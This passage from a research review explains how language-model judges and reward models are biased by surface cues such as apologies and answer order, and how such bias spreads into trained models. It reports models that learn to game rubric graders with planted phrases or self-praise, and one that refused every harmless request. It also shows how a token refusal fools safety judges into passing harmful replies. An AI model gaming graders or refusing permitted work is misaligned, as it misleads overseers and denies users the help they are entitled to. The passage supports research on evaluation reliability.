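If they all make the same mistakes, the jury is still wrong 20% of the time. Voting can even strengthen a shared bias. If an apology wins each judge's vote on 70% of close pairs, independently, it wins the jury's vote on

3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 78.4%

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tried to avoid this by choosing judges whose biases differed. They picked Command R Plus for its resistance to cues, and Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B for their agreement with people and their opposite preferences on answer order. This jury was less sensitive to cues than juries made up of all the larger or all the smaller models, but apologies and answer order still affected its verdicts. The members' individual results suggest why:

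| Judge | Preference for the apology, near-identical pairs | Win-rate shift from an apology | Win-rate shift towards the first position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 | −16 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 13 |

Two of the three judges strongly favoured the answer with an apology on near-identical pairs, and two favoured whichever answer came first on real pairs. In a majority vote, two judges with the same bias can outvote the third.

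Averaging the judges' win rates takes into account the size of each bias as well as its direction. It would leave a shift of (18 − 16 + 13) / 3 = 5 points for answer order and about 4 points for the apology, where all three shifts are in the same direction and don't cancel. Replacing Command R Plus with Command R, which penalised apologies by 8 points, would bring the average for apologies close to zero. But Command R also penalised citations by 8 points, which would give the new jury a different bias, so a jury chosen to balance one cue has to be tested on the others.

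The three-judge jury agreed with human annotators on 70% of pairs overall, compared with 71% for Llama 3 70B alone, and cost about three times as much to run. For toxicity ratings, however, Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that combining three judges based on different models reduced the average deviation from human ratings by 35%.

Sending split votes to human reviewers is a sensible use of a jury. It won't catch errors that all the judges share, since those votes are unanimous.

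### Aligning judges without human labels

UDA, the method from Zhang and colleagues, trains a small neural network to correct judges' verdicts without retraining the judges or using human labels. It builds on Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player gains more points for an unexpected win. After each comparison, a model's rating *R* changes by

*K*(*r* − *p*)

where *r* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, *p* is the expected chance of winning, and *K* sets how much one result counts.

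For each comparison, the network measures how similar the two answers are to each other and to the judge's own answer to the same prompt. It then adjusts *K* and replaces the win or loss with a value between 0 and 1. A suspicious result, such as a judge preferring an answer that closely resembles its own, can therefore count for less. Training pulls each judge's ratings towards the average across all judges.

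On 100 new prompts, UDA reduced the spread between ten judges' ratings by 63.4% and raised their average correlation with human ratings from 0.651 to 0.812. However, simply averaging the judges' original ratings gave a correlation of 0.89, so a developer who already has verdicts from every judge would do better to average them. UDA is more useful for correcting a single judge afterwards, although that judge still has to answer every prompt itself.

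Judges can agree more closely without becoming more accurate. When Zhang and colleagues removed the comparisons with the judge's own answer, the judges agreed even more closely, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.510, lower than with no correction. Zhang and colleagues also warn that UDA may reinforce a bias that most judges share. Most of Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's judges favoured apologies, so aligning those judges with their average could build that preference into the corrected ratings. Developers need some human labels to detect a shared bias, even if the correction method doesn't use them.

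### What to report

Zhou, Ye and colleagues recommend publishing a judge's sensitivity to style beside any safety score it produces. This table shows what such a report could look like, using their results for GPT-4o-mini with the longer rubric:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Judge and settings | GPT-4o-mini, longer rubric, temperature 0, one grading per reply |
| Material | 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals from JailbreakBench |
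| Score | 97.0% of harmful replies labelled unsafe |
| Noise floor | 0.5% |
| Token refusal, harmful replies | Flip rate 19.9% (95% interval 15.0 to 24.0%); 58 verdicts moved to safe, 2 to unsafe |
| Reflection on ethics, harmful replies | Flip rate 4.8%; 14 moved to safe, 5 to unsafe |
| Moralising ending, harmful replies | Flip rate 0.0%; none moved to safe, 7 to unsafe |
| Promise to comply, refusals | Flip rate 1.9% |
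| Score with the token refusal added | 78.3% of harmful replies labelled unsafe |

The last row shows that the worst cue reduced the number of harmful replies the judge caught from 291 to 235 out of 300. The judge missed 58 that it had caught before and caught 2 that it had missed. With the moralising ending, seven verdicts changed, but only the counts show this because the flip rate is zero.

Verdicts can vary even at temperature 0. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain that a provider's servers may group requests differently each time, which slightly changes the calculation and can change a close verdict. If the judge is a jury or uses an adjusted score, the tests should cover the whole system, because testing the parts separately doesn't show how they behave together.

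Anyone who ranks models should also report how stable the ranking is. Zhou, Ye and colleagues repeatedly resampled the replies from four models, without adding any cues. For six of the seven judges, the model originally ranked safest stayed in first place in only 39% to 85% of the samples. The four models' scores were so close that the researchers couldn't tell whether the cues had changed the ranking.

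## Removing cue effects from AI feedback used in training

A developer who finds that a surface cue biases a judge can adjust the scores the judge has already produced. The bias is much harder to correct once the judge's verdicts have been used to train another model, because that model may now put the cue in its own replies.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

AI feedback usually reaches the trained model in three steps:

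1. The judge compares pairs of sampled replies. When two replies are about equally good, it picks the one with the cue slightly more often.
2. A reward model learns scores that reproduce those choices, so it gives the cue a small bonus.
3. The model in training writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely.

Most of the amplification can happen in the third step. Training usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, and a number β sets the strength of that penalty. If replies with and without the cue are otherwise equal, the best solution is

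new odds of the cue = old odds × e^(bonus / β)

Suppose a judge picks the reply with a sympathetic opening in 60% of close pairs. The reward model then gives that opening a bonus of ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. The original model opens 20% of its replies this way (odds of 0.25). With β = 0.1, the odds rise to 14.4, so about 94% of replies open with sympathy. Doubling β to 0.2 lowers this to 65%. Real training may stop before it reaches this point, but a 60% preference in the judge can lead the trained model to use the opening in far more than 60% of its replies.

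### From biased data to a biased model

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) traced the effect of formatting through all three steps. They first removed every training example with a list. The resulting reward model chose the reply with a list in 51% of pairs that differed only in whether they used one. Adding pairs in which the reply with a list was always preferred, equal to 0.7% of the data, raised this to 77.5%. For bold text, the same share of added pairs raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%.

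The researchers then had four reward models pick the best and worst of five replies to each prompt, and trained Llama-3-8B on those choices. All four trained models used more bold text and lists than the original model. One of them had learned from a reward model with no preference for lists, so such a preference can't explain all of the increase. Perhaps the replies with lists were also better, or contained the bold text that this reward model slightly preferred.

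Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on a judge's rubric scores. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known bias to such scores. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and added half a point to its score whenever a second judge detected a chosen cue. The cues were particular words, a set format, blessing phrases and self-praise. In six of eight runs, the model learned to produce the cue while its score without the bonus stalled or fell.

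The bonuses considerably reduced quality. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, training without a bonus raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the bonus for blessings, the score reached only 43.2, and with the bonus for self-praise, it fell to 36.1. A half-point bonus is large, given that the researchers counted any score above 0.5 as a success. A natural bias would probably do less damage.

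The habit tended to appear sooner when the cue accompanied good replies early in training. In the instruction-following runs, the chosen words were slightly more common in successful replies, and the habit of using them appeared at step 116. Self-praise was more common in failed replies, and that habit didn't appear until step 478. Apologies are common in safe replies, so a model might learn to exploit a harm judge's preference for them fairly quickly.

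Testing the trained model with a second language-model judge may not reveal the damage. On an instruction-following test, the model rewarded for self-praise scored 23.7, against 33.3 for the model trained without a bonus. But it scored higher on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares replies (10.5 against 8.5). The researchers suspect that such judges favor habits that some of these models had learned. Self-praise also occurs without a planted bonus. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an earlier report of models that misled the grader by adding long evaluations of their own work.

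### Habits from harmlessness feedback

The evidence from real harmlessness feedback is less precise. *Constitutional AI* reports that too much training on AI harmlessness labels could make a model harsh towards people who sent provocative requests. The model could also add stock reassurance, such as ["you are valid, valued, and cared for"], to most of its replies to them. The paper gives examples of these habits but no counts. The judge may not have been biased, since one of its principles called for politeness.

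The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory replies. When the judge reasoned before answering, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so the researchers also limited them to between 40 and 60%. A label of 99% trains the reward model towards a score gap of 4.6, while a label of 60% trains it towards a gap of only 0.41. This limit made the trained model's replies less extreme, but it weakens the reward for real safety as well as for stock phrases.

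*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an early OpenAI reward model trained on human labels, with safety comparisons making up only 1% of the data. For harmless requests, too few of those comparisons rated a refusal as the worse reply. The language model trained with this reward model refused every harmless request in the test set. After the researchers added more comparisons of this kind, a later version still answered only 84.7% of harmless requests. Refusing changes the substance of a reply, so it isn't a surface cue, but the result shows how a small imbalance in the data can dominate a model's behaviour.

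None of these studies measures how much more a model apologises or lectures after training on a harm judge with a known bias.

### Training a model to be warm

A judge that rewards warmth could make the trained model warmer, which may have drawbacks. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote 3,667 replies from real conversations to be warmer while keeping the content, then fine-tuned five models on them, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B.

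The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points after accounting for differences between models and tasks. When users stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The gap was 11.9 points when users said they were sad, compared with 6.8 for the plain questions.

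Several controls suggest that the warmth itself was responsible. Two models trained on cold versions of the same replies did about as well as the originals or better. Adjusting for length barely changed the result, and the warm models mostly kept their scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before, so a safety test that counts refusals would not have detected the problem. GPT-4o, which can react to tone, graded the answers, but the researchers checked its grades against human ones.

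This experiment trained warmth by imitation, with no judge or reward model. It shows that training a model to be warmer can lead to errors, but not that feedback from a biased judge would lead to the same ones. A judge that also checked facts might prevent some of them. Most general-purpose judges also seem to penalise emotional answers, at least in maths and general chat, so it isn't certain that their feedback would make a model warmer.

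### Changing what the reward model learns

One remedy is counterfactual data augmentation, which adds altered copies of existing examples to the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues found pairs of replies in which neither had a given feature, such as jargon. They had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing reply and kept the original winner. Training on these pairs reduced the reward models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length.

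The treatment increased disagreement for two features, from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had not been choosing either feature more often than people did, so the new pairs taught them to avoid features they hadn't overvalued. A developer can reduce the risk of this overcorrection by measuring each bias before trying to remove it.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds training pairs that should be judged as ties. It takes two answers to one question and attaches them to an unrelated question, so that neither answer is useful. Training a reward model to call these pairs ties teaches it not to credit an answer for using a list unless the list's content is relevant.

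Another approach gives the reward model two outputs, or heads. ODIN, a 2024 method that Zhou, Huang and colleagues cite, uses one head for length and one for quality:

reward = quality + length

During training, the sum of the quality head's and length head's scores has to predict which reply people prefer, while the method pushes the quality scores to be uncorrelated with length. The developer then discards the length head and trains the new model on the quality scores alone. Like the regression for length described earlier, this can remove credit for useful detail. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues explored a two-headed model for formatting because filtering out the affected examples discarded too much data.

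Other methods try to keep the cue out of the reward model's internal representation of a reply. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), the average reward for maths answers stayed almost flat across lengths, with a standard deviation of 0.03, while ordinary reward models tended to give long answers lower rewards. To study sycophancy, several papers, including *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), add the exact phrase "Yes, you are right." to the training data. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), an ordinary reward model's worst-case accuracy was 47% when that phrase accompanied correct answers in training. A fixed phrase is a clean test, but it is probably much easier to remove than subtle agreement.

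### Rewards from explicit rules

Mu and colleagues left the reward model alone and added a second reward. A grader model estimates the probability that each of a series of short statements about the reply is true, such as that it contains an apology or judgmental language. The total is

total reward = ordinary reward + *w*₁*φ*₁ + *w*₂*φ*₂ + …

where each *φ* is a probability and each *w* is its weight. The researchers chose the weights so that a brief, polite refusal would outscore a preachy one, and a preachy one would outscore a reply with forbidden content. An apology can earn credit in a real refusal, but forbidden content anywhere puts a reply in the lowest class. An apology in front of a full set of dangerous instructions therefore shouldn't save it, provided that the grader notices the instructions.

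Human evaluators found that the resulting model answered 97.0% of harmless requests, compared with 84.7% for the model trained on human safety labels. But it was slightly less safe, with 97.3% of its replies free of forbidden content, compared with 100% for the model trained on human labels. In a comparison of smaller models, the method also produced refusals in the ideal style less often (76.7% against 93.8%). The method depends heavily on the grader. Accuracy on the statements ranged from 44% for the smallest grader to 94% for the largest.

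### Bias-aware training

Zhou, Huang and colleagues trained judges on all twelve biases in JudgeBiasBench. They added randomly chosen biases to each pair in a public preference dataset. For biases in the text, such as length or confidence, GPT-4o wrote extra losing replies that contained subtle errors and strongly displayed the cue. For biases in the context, they changed the order of the replies or added a note, such as a claim that most people preferred the worse reply.

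GPT-4o then checked whether the original winner was still better in each new example, and this check removed 11.9% of them. A second model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, agreed with 83.7% of these decisions, only slightly more than the 79% expected if two checkers each kept 88.1% of examples at random. Stronger support comes from two doctoral students, who examined 100 of the remaining examples and found the cue in 87 and the right winner in 96.

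The researchers trained two kinds of judge. For judges that write out a verdict, they first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on reasoning written by GPT-4o, with 100 examples for each bias. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the judge wrote four verdicts on each pair. Each verdict earned 1 point if it was right and lost half a point if it was badly formatted. Training raised the probability of verdicts that scored above the average for their group of four.

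Reward models learned from a contrastive loss, which compares the better reply with all the worse ones at once:

loss = −ln [ e^(*s*⁺/*τ*) / (e^(*s*⁺/*τ*) + e^(*s*⁻/*τ*) + Σ e^(*s̃*/*τ*)) ]

Here *s*⁺ is the score of the better reply, *s*⁻ is the score of the original worse one, and each *s̃* is the score of an added reply with a cue. The constant *τ*, set to 0.5, controls how much small score gaps matter. A reward model can lower this loss by detecting the errors in the added replies, or simply by giving a low score to any reply with the cue.

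The table shows how often cues overturned a correct preference on JudgeBiasBench (the bias sensitivity rate), along with accuracy.

| Judge | Training | Bias sensitivity rate | Accuracy without the cue | Accuracy with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, written verdict | None | 26.9% | 71.8% | 61.4% |
| Qwen, written verdict | Same method, ordinary data | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% |
| Qwen, written verdict | Bias-aware | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
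| Qwen reward model | Ordinary | 33.3% | 77.0% | 56.9% |
| Qwen reward model | Bias-aware | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% |
| Llama reward model | Ordinary | 31.2% | 79.8% | 60.0% |
| Llama reward model | Bias-aware | 9.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% |

For the judge that writes its verdicts, training on ordinary data accounts for about 6 points of the 16-point fall, and the special data for the other 10. Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's reasoning did little by itself, leaving the rate at 26.4%, while reinforcement learning without that stage brought it to 12.7%. For the Qwen reward model, the special data mattered far more than the choice of loss. Adding that data reduced the rate from 33.3% to 14.4% with a standard pairwise loss and from 30.4% to 12.2% with the contrastive loss.

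Smaller differences are harder to interpret. The written-verdict judge's rate was 10.8% with one special pair for every four ordinary pairs, 15.1% with two, and 11.1% with three. This pattern has no obvious explanation, so rates may vary by a few points between training runs. More special data also tended to lower the judge's agreement with general benchmarks. Even with the best mix, the trained judges in the table scored 2.6 to 4.0 points lower on JudgeBench than they did with ordinary training.

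### Whether the judge learned to punish the cue

After bias-aware training, all three judges were more accurate with the cue than without it. A judge that ignored the cue should be about equally accurate in both cases. The published figures for the Qwen reward model show what happened:

correct verdicts lost: 75.5 × 0.122 = 9.2 points

wrong verdicts corrected: (80.5 − 75.5) + 9.2 = 14.2 points

The new judge had been wrong on 24.5% of the original pairs, and adding a cue corrected 58% of those mistakes. With ordinary training, adding a cue corrected 24% of the judge's mistakes. The new judge may have learned to mark down the reply favoured by the cue, because the cue always favoured the wrong reply in the special training data.

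The benchmark's filtering may also have left pairs that are easier to judge. Claude-3.7-Sonnet, which had no such training, corrected 291 of its 727 mistakes (40%) when the cues were present. Easier pairs could therefore explain some of the improvement, although 58% is considerably higher.

JudgeBiasBench already contains a partial check for whether a judge has learned to penalize notes about gender and race. The benchmark puts these notes on the better reply, while the special training data put such cues on the worse one, so a judge that had learned to penalize them should do badly on those pairs. But Zhou, Huang and colleagues report only the combined error rate across all cues for the trained judges. In the reward-model test, that rate is 12.2%, and 624 of the 3,004 pairs use identity cues. The error rate on those 624 pairs could therefore be as high as 59% if no other cue caused an error.

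A full check would also add each cue to the better reply, as Lukassen and colleagues did with citations. If accuracy then falls, the judge is penalizing the cue. For a harm judge, a tester could add an apology to the safer reply and see whether the judge still picks that reply.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of check on Qwen3-4B in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*. The model chose between a right and a wrong answer to an exam question, with a note claiming that most people chose one of them. They compared training in which the claimed majority was always wrong with training in which it was right half the time. The table shows how often the model kept its original choice after seeing the note.

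| Training | Majority wrong | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 90.4% |
| Majority always wrong | 84.2% | 71.2% |
| Majority right half the time | 80.0% | 89.7% |

The one-sided training made the model discount the majority view even when it was right. Balanced training gave nearly the same protection without this side effect. The questions had known answers, so the figures may not carry over to harm ratings, but bias-aware training places its cues in the same one-sided way.

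Balanced training on majority claims also helped with irrelevant remarks, raising the share of choices kept despite a misleading remark from 40.6% to 79.7%. It helped only slightly with claims of authority (68.5% to 72.9%) and not with answer order, so developers can't assume that training on one cue will fix the others. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data was less reliable. In a sample of 50 replies, the fine-tuned model mentioned thinking independently in 89% but used relevant subject knowledge in only 12%, so a judge's statement that it will ignore a cue is poor evidence that it does.

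To balance apologies in a harm judge's training data, a developer would need harmful replies with and without an apology, and safe replies with and without one. If apologies are equally common in the harmful and safe replies, they no longer predict the right label. Adding only harmful replies with apologies could teach the judge to treat an apology as a sign of harm.

### Measuring the model that learns from the judge

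The methods were evaluated with different measures, so the gains in this table can't be ranked. The last column shows whether the researchers also tested a model trained on the corrected feedback.

| Method | Reported gain | Tested a model trained on the feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual augmentation, Bharadwaj and colleagues | Disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% | No |
| Bias-aware training, Zhou, Huang and colleagues | Bias sensitivity fell from 20.7% to 10.8% (written verdicts) and from 33.3% to 12.2% (Qwen reward model) | No |
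| Balanced cues, Wang, Zhao and colleagues | Choices kept against a wrong majority rose from 63.6% to 80.0% | No |
| Rule-based rewards, Mu and colleagues | Harmless requests answered rose from 84.7% to 97.0% | Yes |
| Causal reward model, *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) | The planted phrase of agreement became less common | Yes |
| Random removal of criteria, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) | Rubric scores became harder to exploit | Yes |

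*Rubric Dropout* removes a random part of the rubric at each training step, so a model can't rely on satisfying the same criteria every time. Removing 30 to 50% worked best. The researchers graded the trained model with both the training judge and a stronger one. This can show when a model has learned to score well only with the training judge, but it wouldn't reveal a bias that both judges share.

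Mu and colleagues come closest to the test needed for harm ratings, since they had people assess the trained model and also measured the style of its refusals. However, they compared different sources of feedback, not the same judge before and after a known bias was removed. A developer could make that comparison by training two copies of a model on the same prompts, one with the original judge and one with the corrected judge. The developer would count how often the cue appears in each copy's replies and have people rate the replies without knowing which copy wrote them. The prompts should include cases where the cue is appropriate, such as a bereavement that calls for condolences, because overcorrecting the judge could also lower the count.

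## Mistaken values or a grader that tracks approval

A judge that calls dangerous instructions safe because they follow an apology might have a wrong idea of safety. It might also have picked up a habit from its training data, or it might be answering a different question from the one the developer intended. Which explanation is correct affects how to repair the judge, and it also matters in a long-running debate about whether language models have made human values easier to specify.

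### Three explanations and their predictions

A judge with a mistaken standard counts the cue as part of what makes a reply good. It treats an apology as really making a reply safer, as a person might think an insult is less serious if the speaker smiles.

A judge with a learned shortcut scores answers higher for features that were common in approved answers during training. Models usually apologise when they refuse, so an apology may raise the score even if the judge, when asked, would answer that apologies don't make instructions less dangerous. Human raters may have rewarded the feature itself, or it may have been common in replies they approved for other reasons.

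A judge can also interpret the substance of the replies correctly but grade them on a vaguer question than the developer intended, such as which one sounds more like a safe assistant. An apology is relevant to that question, so it can reasonably affect the verdict.

These explanations can overlap, because training could be what leads a judge to read its instructions so loosely. In their pure forms, though, they make different predictions:

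| Test | Mistaken standard | Learned shortcut | Vaguer question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a clearer instruction | The effect mostly remains | The effect shrinks, mainly for cues the instruction names | The effect shrinks for all cues |
| Ask whether the cue matters | The judge says yes | The judge says no, but the cue still sways it | The judge says no, and a clear question stops the effect |
| Compare models | Models trained on similar text react alike | Reactions depend on each model's training data | Reactions differ under a vague question and converge under a clear one |
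| Set the cue against obvious harm | The cue still earns some credit | The cue can win if training included few such conflicts | The harm wins once the question is clear |

Two of these predictions need qualifying. A judge can follow an instruction that conflicts with its own standard, just as a teacher who values neat handwriting can mark an exam for content alone, so a clearer instruction that works is only mild evidence against a mistaken standard. Training also shapes how a model answers a direct question. People approve of sentences like "An apology doesn't make these instructions safe", so a model could learn to write them without applying them when it grades.

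Near-identical pairs can't distinguish between the explanations, because even a little credit for the cue decides the verdict, whatever the reason for that credit. Apologies had a much weaker effect on pairs from different models, which suggests that the credit was usually small but doesn't show where it came from.

### Evidence from judges' behaviour

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a shorter rubric cut the flip rate for a token refusal from 19.9% to 1.7%. The model stayed the same, so it must have been able to recognise the harm behind the refusal. The longer rubric already warned about tone and false refusals, yet the judge still gave the wrong answer in a fifth of cases. Although this is the result that seems to best fit the explanation that the question was too vague, it looks more like a shortcut that one prompt suppressed better than the other.

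Zhou, Ye and colleagues' results for the two guard models they tested are consistent with this reading. Llama Guard 4 applied the policy it had learned in training and repeated almost all its errors on every run, while gpt-oss-safeguard-20b worked from the rubric and the added passages hardly affected it. A habit fixed in training would produce this pattern, but the guards also differ in other ways, such as that gpt-oss-safeguard-20b reasons before it answers.

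The closest evidence on what judges write about cues comes from their explanations of their verdicts. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash choose between two texts and briefly explain each choice. They labeled the texts with a type of author, such as a human expert or a language model, or with a date, either 1950 or 2025. On everyday factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labeled as the newer one and 42% when it was labeled as the older one. Neither judge ever mentioned a label in its explanations, which instead cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

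*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and found some exceptions. The table shows how far swapping the dates shifted the judges' choices, in percentage points, and how often their reasons mentioned the date.

| Judge | Shift, factual answers | Date mentioned | Shift, short stories | Date mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
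| Gemma-3-27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

On the stories, Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points without a single mention of the date.

A date can be a good reason to prefer a factual answer, since one from 1950 may be outdated. Gemma and Qwen often gave it as a reason, as one would expect if they counted recency as part of quality. A shortcut better explains their verdicts on stories, which the date still swayed even though they almost never gave it as a reason. However, the prompt asked only for a brief reason, and a judge that leaves out the date hasn't denied that it matters. A better test would ask the judge directly, "These replies contain the same instructions, and one begins with an apology. Is either less dangerous?" and compare its answer with its verdicts.

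A mistaken standard does not easily explain why judges react to the same cue in opposite ways. On near-identical pairs of replies, Claude 3 Haiku favoured those that ended with an offer of help by 10 points, while Claude 3 Sonnet penalised them by 17. It seems unlikely that two models from the same developer have opposite standards for whether an offer of help makes a reply safe. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant conclude from such reversals that judges rely more on statistical correlations than on broader concepts such as safety.

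Their results only partly support that conclusion. Citations and offers of help also tend to appear in safe replies, so a judge that rewarded the usual features of approved answers should have favoured them as well as apologies, but most judges didn't. The judges may have learned only the strongest of these associations, or they may have noticed that the citations were fake. The apology, which included a refusal, was also the most relevant of the three to judging which reply sounds like a safe assistant's.

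When a cue conflicts with obvious harm, most judges judge by the harm. In *Style Over Substance*, the token refusal changed at most 3.5% of correct verdicts for five of the seven language-model judges. GPT-4o-mini made many errors on disinformation and sexual content but none on malware. If it treated any reply containing a refusal as safer, we might expect some errors on malware too. A mistaken standard could still explain the pattern if the malware looked so dangerous that the credit for refusing didn't change the verdict. Scores on a scale could reveal a small credit that a yes-or-no label hides.

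On balance, learned shortcuts that instructions can partly override fit this evidence better than mistaken standards do. It is harder to tell whether a judge is using a shortcut or answering a vaguer question, because in either case it could recognise the harm and still get the verdict wrong.

### Cue directions inside the judge

Xu and colleagues looked inside the judge for the effects of cues. A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each activation contains 4,096 numbers. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of the judge's prompt, just before the model produced a score. They worked mainly with Llama and repeated parts of the analysis on Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B.

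They found a direction for each cue as follows:

1. They paired each answer with a version containing the cue, and kept the pairs in which the cue had moved the score by at least 2 points in the expected direction.
2. They subtracted the activation for the original answer from the activation for the altered one.
3. They looked for a direction common to these differences, for example by taking a type of average that outliers affect less.
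4. They also trained simple classifiers to separate ordinary activations from strongly affected ones, and took the direction that best told the two groups apart.

The directions from the last two steps had a cosine similarity of 0.55 to 0.65, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, so the two methods agreed roughly. For the five cues analysed this way, a single direction accounted for 39 to 47% of the variation in the differences, and five directions accounted for 83 to 89%, so it is a simplification to speak of "the direction" for a cue.

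To test whether these directions affect scores, the researchers changed the activation at one layer and let the rest of the model run as usual:

*h′* = *h* + *αv*

Here *h* is the original activation, *v* is the cue's direction and *α* sets the size of the change. This technique is called steering. If the direction affects the score, adding it to the activation for an answer without the cue should bias the score, and subtracting it from the activation for an answer with the cue should remove the bias.

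Both worked to some extent. The table shows the results for three unfavourable cues in Llama. The shifts are changes in score from the original answers, in points out of 10.

| | Majority disapproval | "Citation needed" tags | Note that nobody reviewed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift from the written cue | 1.66 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Shift from steering with the cue's direction | 3.43 | 1.62 | 1.13 |
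| Shift from steering with other cues' directions | 1.38 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Shift from steering in random directions | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Bias removed by subtracting the cue's direction | 61% | 62% | 52% |

A strong enough push in any direction might disrupt scoring, so as a control, Xu and colleagues tested five random directions for each cue at the same layer and strength. Across the six cues, the cue's own direction moved scores about 6 to 11 times as far as the random ones. Directions taken from other cues had an intermediate effect, so the cues seem to affect the score partly through a shared mechanism.

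The researchers describe subtracting the direction as restoring fair scores, but 38 to 48% of the bias remained. On answers they hadn't used to find the direction, subtracting it removed only 45 to 54% of the bias. Steering moved ordinary answers' scores about twice as far as the written cue did, because the researchers looked for the strongest push that still produced valid scores and preserved the ranking of answers at least as well as the cue. The steering shows how much the direction can influence scores, but it doesn't closely imitate the cue's normal effect.

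The directions may also partly represent a low score, whatever its cause, because the researchers chose pairs in which the score had changed. If they represented nothing else, other cues' directions should have worked just as well, but they didn't. To test whether the judge treats a cue as a real flaw, researchers could compare the cue's direction with the one that separates right answers from wrong ones. A close match would support the view that the judge's standard is mistaken, while a weak match would suggest that the cue affects the score in some other way.

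Xu and colleagues then used the directions to predict when the judge would go wrong. They measured how far each activation lay along these directions and gave the measurements to a simple statistical model, which estimated whether the score would drop by at least 1 point. They trained the model on six benchmarks and tested it on three others, covering social reasoning, stereotypes and graduate-level science. Its AUC on the unseen benchmarks was 0.82. AUC is the chance that a predictor assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen biased case than to a randomly chosen fair one, so guessing scores 0.5. A language model that read only the text scored about 0.63. A more complex predictor did better on familiar benchmarks (0.93) but worse on the new ones (0.75).

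A developer could use such a predictor to decide which verdicts to send to a person. But much of its success may come from recognising which cue is present, since some cues lower Llama's scores much more than others.

These results come from three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, grading mostly factual and reasoning questions. None of them rated harm, and apologies weren't among the cues. The strict prompt didn't specify what the scores should measure, so other reviewers' opinions might have seemed relevant. Steering along the directions was enough to move scores, but this doesn't show that cues normally act through them. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using other methods to trace how cues affect scores, such as copying selected activations from one run into another.

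The results are compatible with all three explanations, because each would leave some trace in the activations. Repeating the measurements with a clear rubric would be more informative. If the shift in activations disappeared, the judge was probably answering a vaguer question without the rubric. If the shift remained but no longer affected the score, the judge would still be detecting the cue but not using it.

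### Separate representations of harm and refusal

Research on chat models suggests that a judge that confuses refusing with being harmless may still have separate internal concepts for the two. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined a chat model's activations at the last token of the user's request and at the end of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn. At the end of the request, harmful requests formed one group and harmless ones another, whether or not the model went on to refuse. At the end of the prompt, the groups depended on whether the model refused. The researchers took a harm direction from the first point and a refusal direction from the second.

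Pushing activations along either the harm direction or the refusal direction could make a model refuse a harmless request, so refusals alone couldn't show that the two directions meant different things. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* therefore added a question to each request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. For harmless requests, pushing along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", so a model can refuse a request while representing it as harmless.

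In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found separate harm and refusal directions in five model families, both when models read requests and when they wrote replies. The separation depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, they are closely aligned around layer 12 and diverge most in the late layers. There is some doubt about what the harm direction measures, because in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the last token of the request explained the readings on this direction in 71 of 75 training runs.

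These studies didn't examine a model grading someone else's reply. If the same separation exists in a judge, an apology before dangerous instructions could strengthen the refusal signal and leave the harm signal unchanged. A judge that used both signals for its verdict would then make the mistake seen in the apology tests. This can't fully explain every judge's mistakes, because Qwen3Guard-8B often changed its harm verdict without mistaking the reply for a refusal. Measuring both signals in a guard model, with and without the apology, would test the idea.

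### The argument about specifying human values

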